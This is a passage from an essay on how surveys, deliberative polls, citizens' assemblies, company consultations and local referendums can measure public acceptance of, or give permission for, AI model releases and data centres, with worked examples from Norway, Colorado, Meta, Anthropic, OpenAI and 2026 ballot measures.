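People often answer a pollster's question without having thought about it before. The political scientist Philip Converse showed how common this might be in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

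If 30% of people had a settled opinion and the other 70% answered at random, 65% would give the same answer twice. The first group would always repeat its answer, and half of the second would do so by luck. Converse thought something like this was happening on the most obscure question, which asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change.

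Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of this instability even if people's opinions were steady. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman suggested in 1992 that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind first. Their explanation fits opinion on AI well. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least 21% must have expected both. Which of the two beliefs those people think of first will depend on whether a question opens with cancer research or with hackers.

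In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. A pollster who leaves out those options will record opinions for people who would rather not take a side.

To measure how much wording matters, a pollster can split the sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question. Comparing separate polls is a poor substitute. YouGov (2026) asked Americans two similar questions about the pace of AI three weeks apart. In the first poll, 71% said "too fast". In the second, Democrats matched that figure, but independents and Republicans fell below it. The wording could explain the drop, but so could the news or chance.

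In the classic split-sample experiment, from 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a matching group said it should "forbid" them. Not allowing speeches and forbidding them are the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Support for blocking an AI model's release could easily depend in the same way on whether a pollster asks if a regulator should "forbid" it or "not allow" it.

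Researchers have run a few such experiments on AI. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described the same systems to different people as "artificial intelligence", "an algorithm" or "a computer program", among other terms. The choice of term changed how complex people thought the technology was and, for some uses, how much they trusted it. GovAI's *Appendix B*, from an early American survey, also includes randomized experiments. But these studies didn't cover releasing a particular model, so they can't be used to estimate how many points a slanted question would add to support for Astra.

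### Four things a "yes" can mean

Even a well-worded question may measure the wrong thing. People who cite polls on AI tend not to distinguish between liking AI, trusting the people in charge of it, accepting a particular decision, and giving permission for that decision.

Surveys can most easily measure whether people like AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned, and 37% felt both equally. But these feelings may not match the uses people accept. A nurse who dislikes AI may still accept software that reads scans because it catches tumours, while someone who loves chatbots may not want one involved in parole decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but fewer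 than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

Survey answers about trust are harder to interpret. When Fox asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI, 28% named the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The industry's lead doesn't show that voters trust it, because a voter who distrusts every option still has to choose one or say that nobody should regulate AI, as 11% did. People also want regulation from a government they doubt. In January, 63% of voters in a Fox poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. In May, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). A politician who quoted only one of these results could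 mislead people about the other.

Few surveys ask about a particular decision. Gallup came close by asking who should test AI systems before their release. People could pick more than one answer, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. This is useful to anyone writing a law on testing, but it doesn't show that people would accept the release of a model that had passed.

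A survey cannot grant permission. The 2,051 people who answered the CBS survey had no authority over AI companies and didn't believe they were exercising any. A respondent who says a release "sounds fine" is not obliged to accept its consequences, and she might well have thought longer if her answer had decided whether the release went ahead.

### Two questions about one release

Suppose a company wants to sell any adult a model that can find unknown security flaws, and hires a pollster to show that the public agrees. A poor question would be:

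> Do you support the responsible release of advanced AI that will help doctors find cures and keep our country ahead of its rivals?

The word "responsible" puts the judgment the public is supposed to make into the question itself. The question also includes a promise of benefits but no risks, and it doesn't describe what the model does or who could buy it, so someone who said yes could be thinking of almost any product.

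A better question, again with invented figures, would be:

> A company wants to sell an AI model that finds unknown security flaws in software. Security teams could use it to fix flaws faster. Criminals could use it to break into places such as hospitals. In 2,000 tests, people posing as criminals got dangerous help 6 times. The national regulator will decide next month what the company may do. Which decision would you prefer?
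>
> - Let the company sell the model to any adult
> - Let it sell only to security teams that the regulator has checked
> - Make it wait six months for better safeguards, then apply again
> - Refuse permission
> - I don't know enough to say

The pollster should reverse the order of the first four answers for half the sample, and describe the risks before the benefits to a separately chosen random half. If 34% choose open sale when the benefits come first and 26% when the risks come first, the report should include both figures. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide.

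Suppose 30% of all respondents choose open sale, which is the company's plan, 35% choose sale only to security teams, 15% choose a delay, 10% choose refusal and 10% don't know. The company could announce that 65% of the public supports a release, and its critics that 60% rejects the company's plan. Both claims would be accurate, which is a good reason to publish the results for every option.

So far the survey measures only what people prefer. To measure acceptance, the pollster also has to ask, "If the regulator allows sale to any adult, will you go along with that decision, or will you want it reversed?" Many people go along with decisions they would not have made, as the losers of most elections do. If 55% would accept open sale, the regulator has learned something that the 30% figure did not show. A longer briefing and time to discuss it would produce better-informed answers, but that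 would no longer be an ordinary survey.

### Does acceptance make power legitimate?

Suppose the regulator allows the release, and 80% of the public accepts its decision as rightful. On one view, that makes the decision legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to some power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. This is separate from whether the system works well. Social media companies gave billions of people a cheap way to publish, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should decide what everyone sees. Abiri expects AI companies to face similar questions, even if their models behave perfectly.

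He therefore wants the law to help people recognise power as rightful. Institutions that the public already regards as authoritative should make the rules for AI and explain them in familiar terms. Anyone affected by a decision should be able to challenge it before an impartial reviewer.

Stone and Mittelstadt would reply that the 80% could be wrong, as people were about Volkswagen and Wells Fargo. If public belief always followed the facts, a regulator could measure legitimacy with a poll, without working out what makes power rightful. But the people answering the poll must have some standard in mind, and the regulator needs to know whether the company meets it.

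This is partly a dispute about words. Abiri says openly that he is describing what people believe, which is perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that such beliefs matter in practice, because automated systems need public support to keep running, and because activists can use public disapproval to force change, as campaigners against sweatshops did with Nike and Apple. (Abiri cites David Beetham for his definition, though Beetham's own test was harder to pass.)

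The two sides do disagree about cases where a pretence convinces the public. Suppose an AI company sets up an appeals panel of respected retired judges but gives it no power to stop a release. Hardly anyone notices, and the public comes to see the company's releases as rightful. By Abiri's definition, the company has become more legitimate. He would surely object, since he argues that court-like procedures can't make up for rules that no political community wrote. But if the public is satisfied, his objection has to rest on something other than what the public believes. Stone and Mittelstadt have the stronger argument here. Abiri's proposals are still good, because an impartial review that can overturn a decision both leads people to believe the company is legitimate and gives them a reason to believe it.

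Acceptance can also grow with habit, because people stop questioning what they use every day. Stone and Mittelstadt call this embeddedness, and expect it to doubly protect automated systems that run on platforms people already depend on.

So far, Americans have not become less worried about AI in general as more of them have used it. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the latest Rutgers survey. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited was 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026. But habit may affect opinion differently for systems that people rarely notice, such as the software that scores a loan application. If surveys find rising acceptance of such software, pollsters should ask whether people have seen its results or have just stopped thinking about it.

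### Joining acceptance with acceptability

Behnam Taebi, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017) against relying on either public acceptance or ethicists' judgment alone. On this view, even if public acceptance can be mistaken, a decision-maker should not ignore it and leave ethicists to judge whether a release deserves to go ahead.

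His example is a nuclear waste site shared by several countries. Residents near the site might accept it, perhaps because it brings jobs and money. A survey would record their acceptance, but it couldn't include the people who will live there in a thousand years, and it might not cover whether one country should take its neighbours' waste. Ethicists can raise these issues, but if they work alone, they don't know what the residents value or fear, and may leave out something that matters a great deal to the residents.

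Taebi proposes to join the two with a method from John Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium. It starts with people's considered judgements about the case, the moral principles that seem to apply, and background knowledge about how the world works. Where these conflict, the person using the method revises whichever seems weakest, and repeats this until all three fit together. Any of the three can be revised, so a survey result can count against a moral principle, and vice versa.

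Suppose a survey finds that 70% of Americans accept open sale of the security model, mostly because they expect it to make their own computers safer. One principle is that nobody should gain by putting others in danger without protecting them. Background evidence then shows that hospitals abroad would face more attacks and couldn't afford the model. The analysts tell a new sample about this, and many people change their minds. Alternatively, the evidence might show that those hospitals run the same software as American ones and would get the same fixes for free. The principle would then give much less reason to object than it first seemed to.

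Ibo van de Poel, who doubted that informed consent could work for new technologies, has defended a similar approach. He argued in 2016 that public acceptance of a technology can't by itself make it acceptable, but that people's reasons for accepting or rejecting it can be good evidence of whether it is. A survey that only counts answers misses most of that evidence. If 40% of people oppose a release, it matters whether they fear for their jobs, distrust the company or have misread the question, so a pollster should also ask people why.

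A serious weakness of the method is that its result depends on who does the revising. Two careful people could draw different conclusions from the same survey because one gives more weight to safety and the other to medical progress. If the company's own ethicists revise the answers, they can treat every inconvenient one as a misunderstanding. Publishing each revision with the reason for it would let others catch this. But even the fairest analysis ends in a judgement about whether the release deserves acceptance, and the people who made that judgement may have no more right to permit the release than the respondents do.

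## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issue and question experts. The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. It avoids the problems of ordinary surveys, which ask people for opinions they may not have formed yet, and of analysis by ethicists, who can study a release for months without hearing from anyone it affects. A citizens' assembly also consists of randomly chosen people, but it usually meets for longer and drafts recommendations.

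Participants in a deliberative poll fill in their questionnaires privately and don't have to agree with each other. This makes it easier to resist pressure from the group, but they can answer only the questions the organisers wrote. Members of a citizens' assembly can change the question and recommend an option the organisers hadn't listed, such as letting a company sell a hacking tool only to hospitals.

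### The procedure and what goes wrong

Organisers first invite a random sample of people, most of whom decline. In 2022, researchers in Norway drew a sample of 24,001 people for a poll on AI in public services, and 207 took part, fewer than one in a hundred. Organisers can check how much this skews the group by comparing participants with non-participants, which Norway's official registers made easy. The two groups were alike in income, sex and place of birth, but 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants, according to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). People who give up a day to talk about AI are probably also unusually curious about it, but registers don't record that.

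fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page about the wider Norwegian project, reports what makes people more willing to come. It helps to pay them more, to invite people at random instead of relying on volunteers, and not to make them reveal their views in public.

Next, everyone answers a questionnaire. If the organisers send out the briefing first, this survey misses whatever people learned by reading it.

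Experts who disagree with one another then check the briefing. Mistakes at this step are hard to spot because readers don't notice what is missing. A briefing on parole software could give the software's error rate accurately but never mention how often parole boards make mistakes, or that a country could do without the software. The best warning sign is an expert who refuses to approve the text, so the organisers should name everyone who checked it and publish any objections they didn't act on.

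The participants then discuss the briefing in small groups. Many polls on AI use Stanford University's online platform, which puts about ten people in each video call. An automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, prompts people who have said nothing, and lets the group vote on when to move on. This moderator may put off people who distrust AI, which would be a particular problem in a discussion about AI.

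People in a group may follow each other. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,232 statements from 116 groups in a poll held with American colleges. The more support a group's members voiced for a proposal, the further the group tended to move towards it. Members who hadn't spoken about the proposal also tended to move towards it, though less strongly. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, but raising new points had no similar effect. Two groups that read the same briefing could therefore reach quite different views if one included several eloquent engineers, and the poll's results would then depend heavily on who was in each group.

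After the discussion, the groups question a panel of experts. In Norway each group chose two questions by majority vote, and a moderator put the most popular ones to the panel. This saves time, but it can exclude a question that matters only to a few people, such as the one former prisoner in a discussion of parole. Publishing the rejected questions would show whether this had happened.

Everyone then answers the questionnaire again. The average can rise because people have reconsidered or because they have drifted with the group. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings become 4, 6 and 8, the average has risen but their order is the same. If their ratings become 6, 5 and 8, the first person now rates the proposal higher than the second does.

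Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. It is 1 in the first case and 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33, in the second. In two large polls run with Meta, people who deliberated changed places more than people who only answered the survey twice, on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. This suggests that the people who deliberated were reconsidering, although people who left the discussion confused would also change places.

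Finally, the organisers compare the participants' average change between the two surveys with that of a control group, which answers both surveys but doesn't read the briefing or join the discussion. The difference is the effect of deliberation. Without a control group, the organisers can't separate this effect from that of the news or of answering the same questions twice.

### Norway

The Norwegian poll covered three uses of AI by the state: deciding where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave the welfare agency should invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. Of the 207 participants, 118 deliberated and 89 formed the control group. Participants rated each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*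 that participants became more supportive overall after learning more about these cases.

| Use of AI | Participants' average, before and after | Control group's average, before and after | Effect of deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28, then 5.22 | 4.19, then 4.26 | about 0.9 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32, then 5.17 | 4.00, then 4.06 | about 0.8 |
| Parole | 3.58, then 4.49 | 3.49, then 3.42 | about 1.0 |

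These are large changes for one day, and the average view on parole moved from leaning against to leaning in favour. But the questions covered only whether the authorities should be open to using AI. Someone could say yes and still reject a program whose workings are secret, like COMPAS.

The experiment doesn't establish that knowledge produced the support. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale afterwards, while the control group's rating hardly changed. But nobody tested what participants actually knew, and people can feel well informed after a day with experts and still misunderstand how parole software works. The reading, the discussion and the access to experts were also combined, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds.

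The researchers reweighted the results by age, sex and county, but not education, and found almost no difference. If graduates moved by 1.2 points and everyone else by 0.6, the average change would be 0.97 points with 61% graduates and 0.82 points with the 37% in the full sample. The surplus of graduates could therefore inflate the effect somewhat, but the two groups would have to differ much more for it to account for the whole effect.

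### Colorado and Maryland

In October 2025, Stanford ran a deliberative poll on proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

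If the participants were simple random samples, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points nationally (1.96 × √(0.25/202)) and about 14 in Colorado (1.96 × √(0.25/52)). If 60% of the Colorado participants backed a proposal, support among all Coloradans who had deliberated in the same way could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%. Comparing the participants with the control group adds the control group's own error, so a gap between them in the final survey would need to be about 9 points nationally, and 18 in Colorado, to be unlikely to result from chance. Tracking how each person changed is more precise because it removes differences that existed from the start.

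Colorado's law also changed while people were discussing it. The state passed it in 2024 and later postponed enforcement from February to June 2026, Government Technology reports. A working group set up by the governor then proposed replacing it, according to CAID, which tracks state AI laws. Participants who backed a rule in the original law hadn't necessarily backed its replacement. They also weren't discussing chatbots or frontier models, so their views aren't evidence of support for releasing one.

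The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method that leaves out the discussion. Its survey gives people background information, shows them arguments for and against a proposal, and then asks for a decision. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* reports the answers 1,202 adults gave in summer 2025. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass tests for bias and security, among other things, before going into general use.

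People read five arguments on each side. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. At least four in ten must have been convinced by both of the first two arguments, so these people weren't just agreeing with arguments for their own side. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

The arguments may not have changed many minds. In February 2026 the same programme asked about a similar rule in a survey whose published questions included no arguments, and 78% were in favour. Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* also reports that 80% wanted a new federal agency for AI. The two surveys used different wording and took place six months apart, so comparing them is a weak test. The programme could find out whether the arguments matter by showing them to a random half of its next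 sample.

The arguments may also have been unevenly matched. One in favour described software that had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, after which some lost their homes. Most of the arguments against were general, such as that companies have no interest in harming their customers. A concrete story about a useful medical program that testing had delayed might have been more persuasive. The samples came from online panels that people choose to join, and fewer than one in ten of those invited responded.

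### When learning more hardens opposition

In 2003, the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate on genetically modified crops. People held hundreds of meetings and returned about 37,000 feedback forms, most of them hostile to the crops. Anyone could attend, so campaigners turned up in large numbers. A separate representative survey found the public cautious but much less hostile.

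The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who weren't already involved in the issue and had them meet twice, with two weeks in between to find out more. These people became more willing to believe in some benefits, such as those for medicine and poorer countries, but also more worried about the risks and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects. The official report concluded that the more people engaged with the issue, the harder their attitudes became.

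The government didn't treat the result as a veto. In March 2004 it approved one type of modified maize in principle, with conditions, and the company behind the crop soon abandoned it.

*GM Nation?* was a different exercise from the Norwegian poll, and 77 people are too few to measure national opinion, but it shows that opposition can come from knowledge as well as ignorance. A debate on a frontier model's hacking ability could easily increase opposition too, since most people would be hearing about the danger for the first time.

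Informing people is different from persuading them, though both can change minds and both can use true statements. Someone who sets out to inform people doesn't need a particular answer from them, and will publish the result whichever way it goes. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that involving the public would bring AI into line with what society expects, and also "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". The first aim is a good reason to consult people. The second makes sense only if people should end up less anxious, and it would make a consultation that found good reasons for anxiety a failure. A company can guard against this by stating beforehand what it will do if support falls.

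### Consultations run by AI companies

Meta has used deliberative polls more than most companies. Its 2023 forum on chatbots brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The forum was one of the better-designed exercises because Stanford was involved and each country had a control group. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

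The questions included which sources chatbots should draw on, whether they should use people's past conversations, and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. These questions matter to users, but they presuppose that companies will build chatbots. Participants viewed AI more favorably afterwards, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. This is weak evidence of whether they would have approved of Meta's plans, because they had no option to stop any of them.

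Meta later held a forum on AI-powered wearable devices with 300 Americans and 250 Indians, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies in a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, with 503 people in the same two countries. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing. Participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

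That is specific enough for outsiders to check, for example by seeing whether PayPal's agents ask permission before they pay. The companies' own comments were much vaguer. An executive at Cohere, one of the six, said the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. If a company carries on as before, the consultation may have confirmed a good plan, but the public has no evidence that it influenced anything.

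Anthropic went further in one respect, by using the public's preferences to train a model. In 2023 it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow, using Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Participants didn't discuss the statements face to face or question experts. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a written set of principles, and trained a model to follow it. The model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude.

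Anthropic didn't repeat the exercise for Claude's new constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's meetings with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and the company hopes these meetings "might inform" the constitution. Clergy may well give better advice on moral character than a random sample of people would, but most of Claude's users have no more say in choosing these advisers than in choosing the principles.

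According to OODA Loop, OpenAI began seeking public input in 2023 with grants to ten teams, then set up its own team to collect it. In August 2025 it published the results of a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to prompts the company had chosen. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement between these people and the Model Spec, its rulebook for how its models should behave.

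The participants never commented on the rulebook itself. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same replies according to the rules, then compared its rankings with the participants' rankings. If the 80% refers to choices between two replies, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, that the AI model's reading of the rules could be biased, and that it didn't show participants its final proposals.

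OpenAI adopted some suggestions, postponed others and set others aside. It also said it was less likely to change the document's higher-ranking rules, which include the strictest safety limits. This is understandable, since 1,000 people shouldn't be able to vote away a ban on helping with bombs, but it gives the public the least influence over the rules that protect people who don't use the product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that a group of its staff still approves the final changes.

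### Panels with a mandate and global assemblies

Public authorities also consult randomly chosen citizens without promising to follow their advice. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries spent three months discussing how to strengthen democracy, with AI among the topics. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which will "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

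Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that one hundred randomly chosen Americans spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and public petitions. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The panel would therefore influence how models are trained, although AI experts from government and industry would write the panel's learning materials, and a government body would screen the options.

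Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's grant programme, wants to consult the whole world. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, argues that only the AI companies can reach enough people quickly, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Her plan has three stages:

1. Chatbots ask people everywhere what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The companies' models turn the answers into a draft within months.
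2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI moderators.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, send their conclusions to a global assembly, which can approve, change or replace the draft.

Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the users may not represent humanity and models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This is a good argument for improving a flawed draft, but it doesn't show that anyone excluded from the first version had a duty to accept it.

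The companies' stake in the answers is a more serious problem. A company whose chatbot asks a billion people what AI is for also decides how the chatbot words the question and how another model summarises the replies. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft and leave a record, but admits that a few companies would still control them. An independent body could choose the questions, keep the original answers and have people summarise a random sample by hand. If their summary differed much from the models' summary, nobody should rely on the models' version.

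Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, would start with public institutions instead. It wants international AI governance to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on the subject. This would take longer than a chatbot survey, but AI companies would not be running a consultation about themselves.

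### Why should outsiders accept the result?

Cristina Lafont has raised the main objection to giving these groups power. A random sample initially resembles the public, but successful deliberation changes its members' views, so it no longer does. Suppose 40% of Americans support selling a model like Astra to any adult, and support in a sample rises from 40% to 60% over a weekend of deliberation. A nurse who opposes the sale now agrees with most of the country but not with most of the sample. If the decision follows the sample's view, she has to defer to people she didn't choose and can't vote out, and whose reasons she never heard.

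*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin's research group, offers three replies. The first is that the sample shows what the whole public, including the nurse, would think under good conditions. But this is hypothetical consent, which may show that a proposal is reasonable without showing that she agreed to it. She also can't infer what she would have thought, since 40% of the sample still opposed the sale.

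The second reply is to publicise the sample's reasons through the media. This treats the nurse better because she can judge the reasons for herself. If the reasons convince her, though, the 60% figure has added little. The group also accepts that hearing about other people's discussion may have little effect on divisive issues.

The third is to let everyone deliberate. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national "Deliberation Day" in 2004, and automated moderators could make it much cheaper. The group tested these moderators in a poll on climate policy with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, compared with about four expected by chance. So the automated format can change opinion, but that doesn't mean the whole country would take part. In Norway, more than 99% of those invited to a single day's discussion didn't.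 A national event would also be very large, with 20 million groups if 200 million Americans took part in groups of ten.

This third reply would answer Lafont's objection if it worked, because nobody would have to defer to a discussion they had been left out of. People would still need a vote to turn their opinions into a decision.

### What a sample can license

Lafont's objection doesn't rule out giving power to randomly chosen people. Jurors can convict a defendant who never agreed to trust them. They can do so because the law gives them a defined question, rules of evidence and a judge, and because a higher court can correct some of their mistakes. A legislature could give a citizens' panel similar authority over some or all of a particular AI decision, but that authority would come from the legislature, not from the random draw.

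Without such a mandate, a well-run sample can support a claim about informed opinion. Suppose that after 200 Americans study a proposed release, their support for selling the model to any adult falls from 50% to 35%, while 70% would accept its sale to security teams that a regulator has vetted. The company can report those figures with their margins of error, and a regulator can use the 70% as a reason to draft a narrower permission, but neither can say that the public has agreed to it.

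The company would also have to stop claiming that people would support open sale if they understood it better, because the poll tested that prediction. If support had risen to 70% instead, the company would have good evidence for the prediction but would still need permission from someone entitled to give it.

The result also applies only to the population the organisers sampled. Results from two hundred Americans can't show what patients in a Nairobi hospital would say about a model that criminals might use to attack the hospital.

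## Binding permission and the power to withdraw it

Public opinion becomes permission when a rule fixes in advance what the decision-maker must do if people say no. Two votes in August 2026 show the difference. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, people voted 1,033 to 151 against the village supporting a large data centre, according to NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center development*. In Augusta Township, Michigan, about 90% voted against rezoning land for one, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026). The margins were almost the same, but the Wrightstown vote was advisory, so the village board may ignore it, while the Augusta vote cancelled a decision the township's trustees had made a year earlier. Augusta voters knew that a "yes" would approve the rezoning and a "no" would deny it, as WEMU's *Augusta Township voters to decide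 fate of data center rezoning* (2026) explained before the vote.

### Five ways to give permission

A referendum is one of several ways to permit or refuse a decision about AI.

| Instrument | Who decides | How specific it is | How fast it is | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Voters in one place | One question, usually yes or no | Months, often including a petition | Voters, and sometimes the council or a court |
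| Statute | Elected legislators | Usually general rules | Months or years | The legislature, or a court if the law is unconstitutional |
| Agency acting under a statute | Appointed officials | One product, with conditions | Weeks or months, once the statute exists | The agency, a court or the legislature |
| Executive order | One elected leader | Instructions to officials, broad or narrow | Days | The leader, a successor, a court or the legislature |
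| Company's own commitment | Managers or directors | Whatever the company chooses | Days | The company, unless a law or contract binds it |

Voters could approve or refuse the release of a model like Astra, but they could hardly vote again each time OpenAI changed a safeguard. An agency could review every change, within the limits a statute sets.

Presidents can issue executive orders quickly, but their successors can easily revoke them. Joe Biden signed a broad order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Voters had elected both men but never voted on the order itself.

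Company commitments are weaker still. In Delhi Township, Michigan, the developers of a proposed $10 billion data centre promised to abandon it if the community didn't support it, according to WOWO's *Michigan township votes unanimously against proposed $10 billion data center*. Unless such a promise names a deciding vote, the company judges what counts as support. The township board voted 6–0 against the project three days after the announcement, before the developers had applied for anything. Some residents asked whether the loudest opponents spoke for everyone.

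Speed matters more when withdrawing permission than when granting it. A legislature can take a year to decide what risks a release may impose, but if a model starts helping criminals break into hospitals, somebody has to be able to suspend it the same day. One statute can provide for both by setting the limits and giving an agency the power to stop a release that exceeds them.

### What voters decided about data centres

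Americans have had few binding votes on AI models but many on the buildings that house them. These are some of the votes from 2026:

| Place and month | Proposal | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin, April | Require a public vote on tax-funded development districts above $10 million | 2,710 to 1,371 in favour | Covers future districts, but not the data centre already under construction |
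| Monterey Park, California, June | Ban data centres | 10,321 to 1,362 in favour | Only another public vote can lift the ban |
| Augusta Township, Michigan, August | Keep the rezoning for a data centre | About 90% against | Cancels the rezoning |
| Wrightstown, Wisconsin, August | Support infrastructure for a large data centre | 1,033 to 151 against | Advisory only |
| Janesville, Wisconsin, November | Require a public vote on projects above $450 million at a former car factory | 63% in favour | Covers future plans, after a data centre proposal had failed |
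| Trenton, Ohio, November | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts | 80% in favour | Blocks a 1,000-megawatt project and puts a 250-megawatt one in doubt |
| Harwood, North Dakota, November | Slow down industrial projects such as data centres | About three-quarters against | Adds no new restrictions |
| Clarksville, Arkansas, December | Issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, with a large tax cut | About 65% in favour | Financing goes ahead for a project already under construction |

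On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The results are strong evidence about those 41 places but weaker evidence about the rest of the country, because opponents had often put the question on the ballot themselves, and they organise where they expect to win.

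Turnout also limits what the winners can claim. In Port Washington, turnout was 50.88%, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters pass referendum giving them a voice*, so about a third of registered voters voted for the measure. In Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people, the counts reported in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* add up to 11,683 votes. In Clarksville, a town of more than 9,000, about 1,006 people voted, so roughly 650 approved the bonds. All these results are binding, since everyone eligible could have voted, but a company that says "the town wants us" because of 650 votes is exaggerating.

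It is also unclear what changed people's minds before the Clarksville vote. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that the developer, Serverfarm, had given $150,000 to the local school district. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought such spending had won people over. A state representative who supported the project said residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbours, officials and the company. The result alone can't separate these explanations, just as polls alone couldn't isolate the effect of advertising about data centres.

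Wording matters as much on a ballot as in a poll. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that the organiser of the Harwood measure complained about the town's description of it, saying "even I would've voted no". Wrightstown's question was 60 words long and listed video, telecommunications and internet services before it mentioned a data centre. An independent body could write these questions and test them before the vote by asking a few dozen residents what they think a "yes" would do.

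Some ballots gave voters options other than a ban. Evans reports in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) that more than 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, supported a rule requiring data centres that accept tax incentives to take out a bond. The bond works like an insurance policy, backing the companies' promises of local tax revenue. This lets a town approve a data centre without relying on the company's revenue forecast.

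### Votes that never happened

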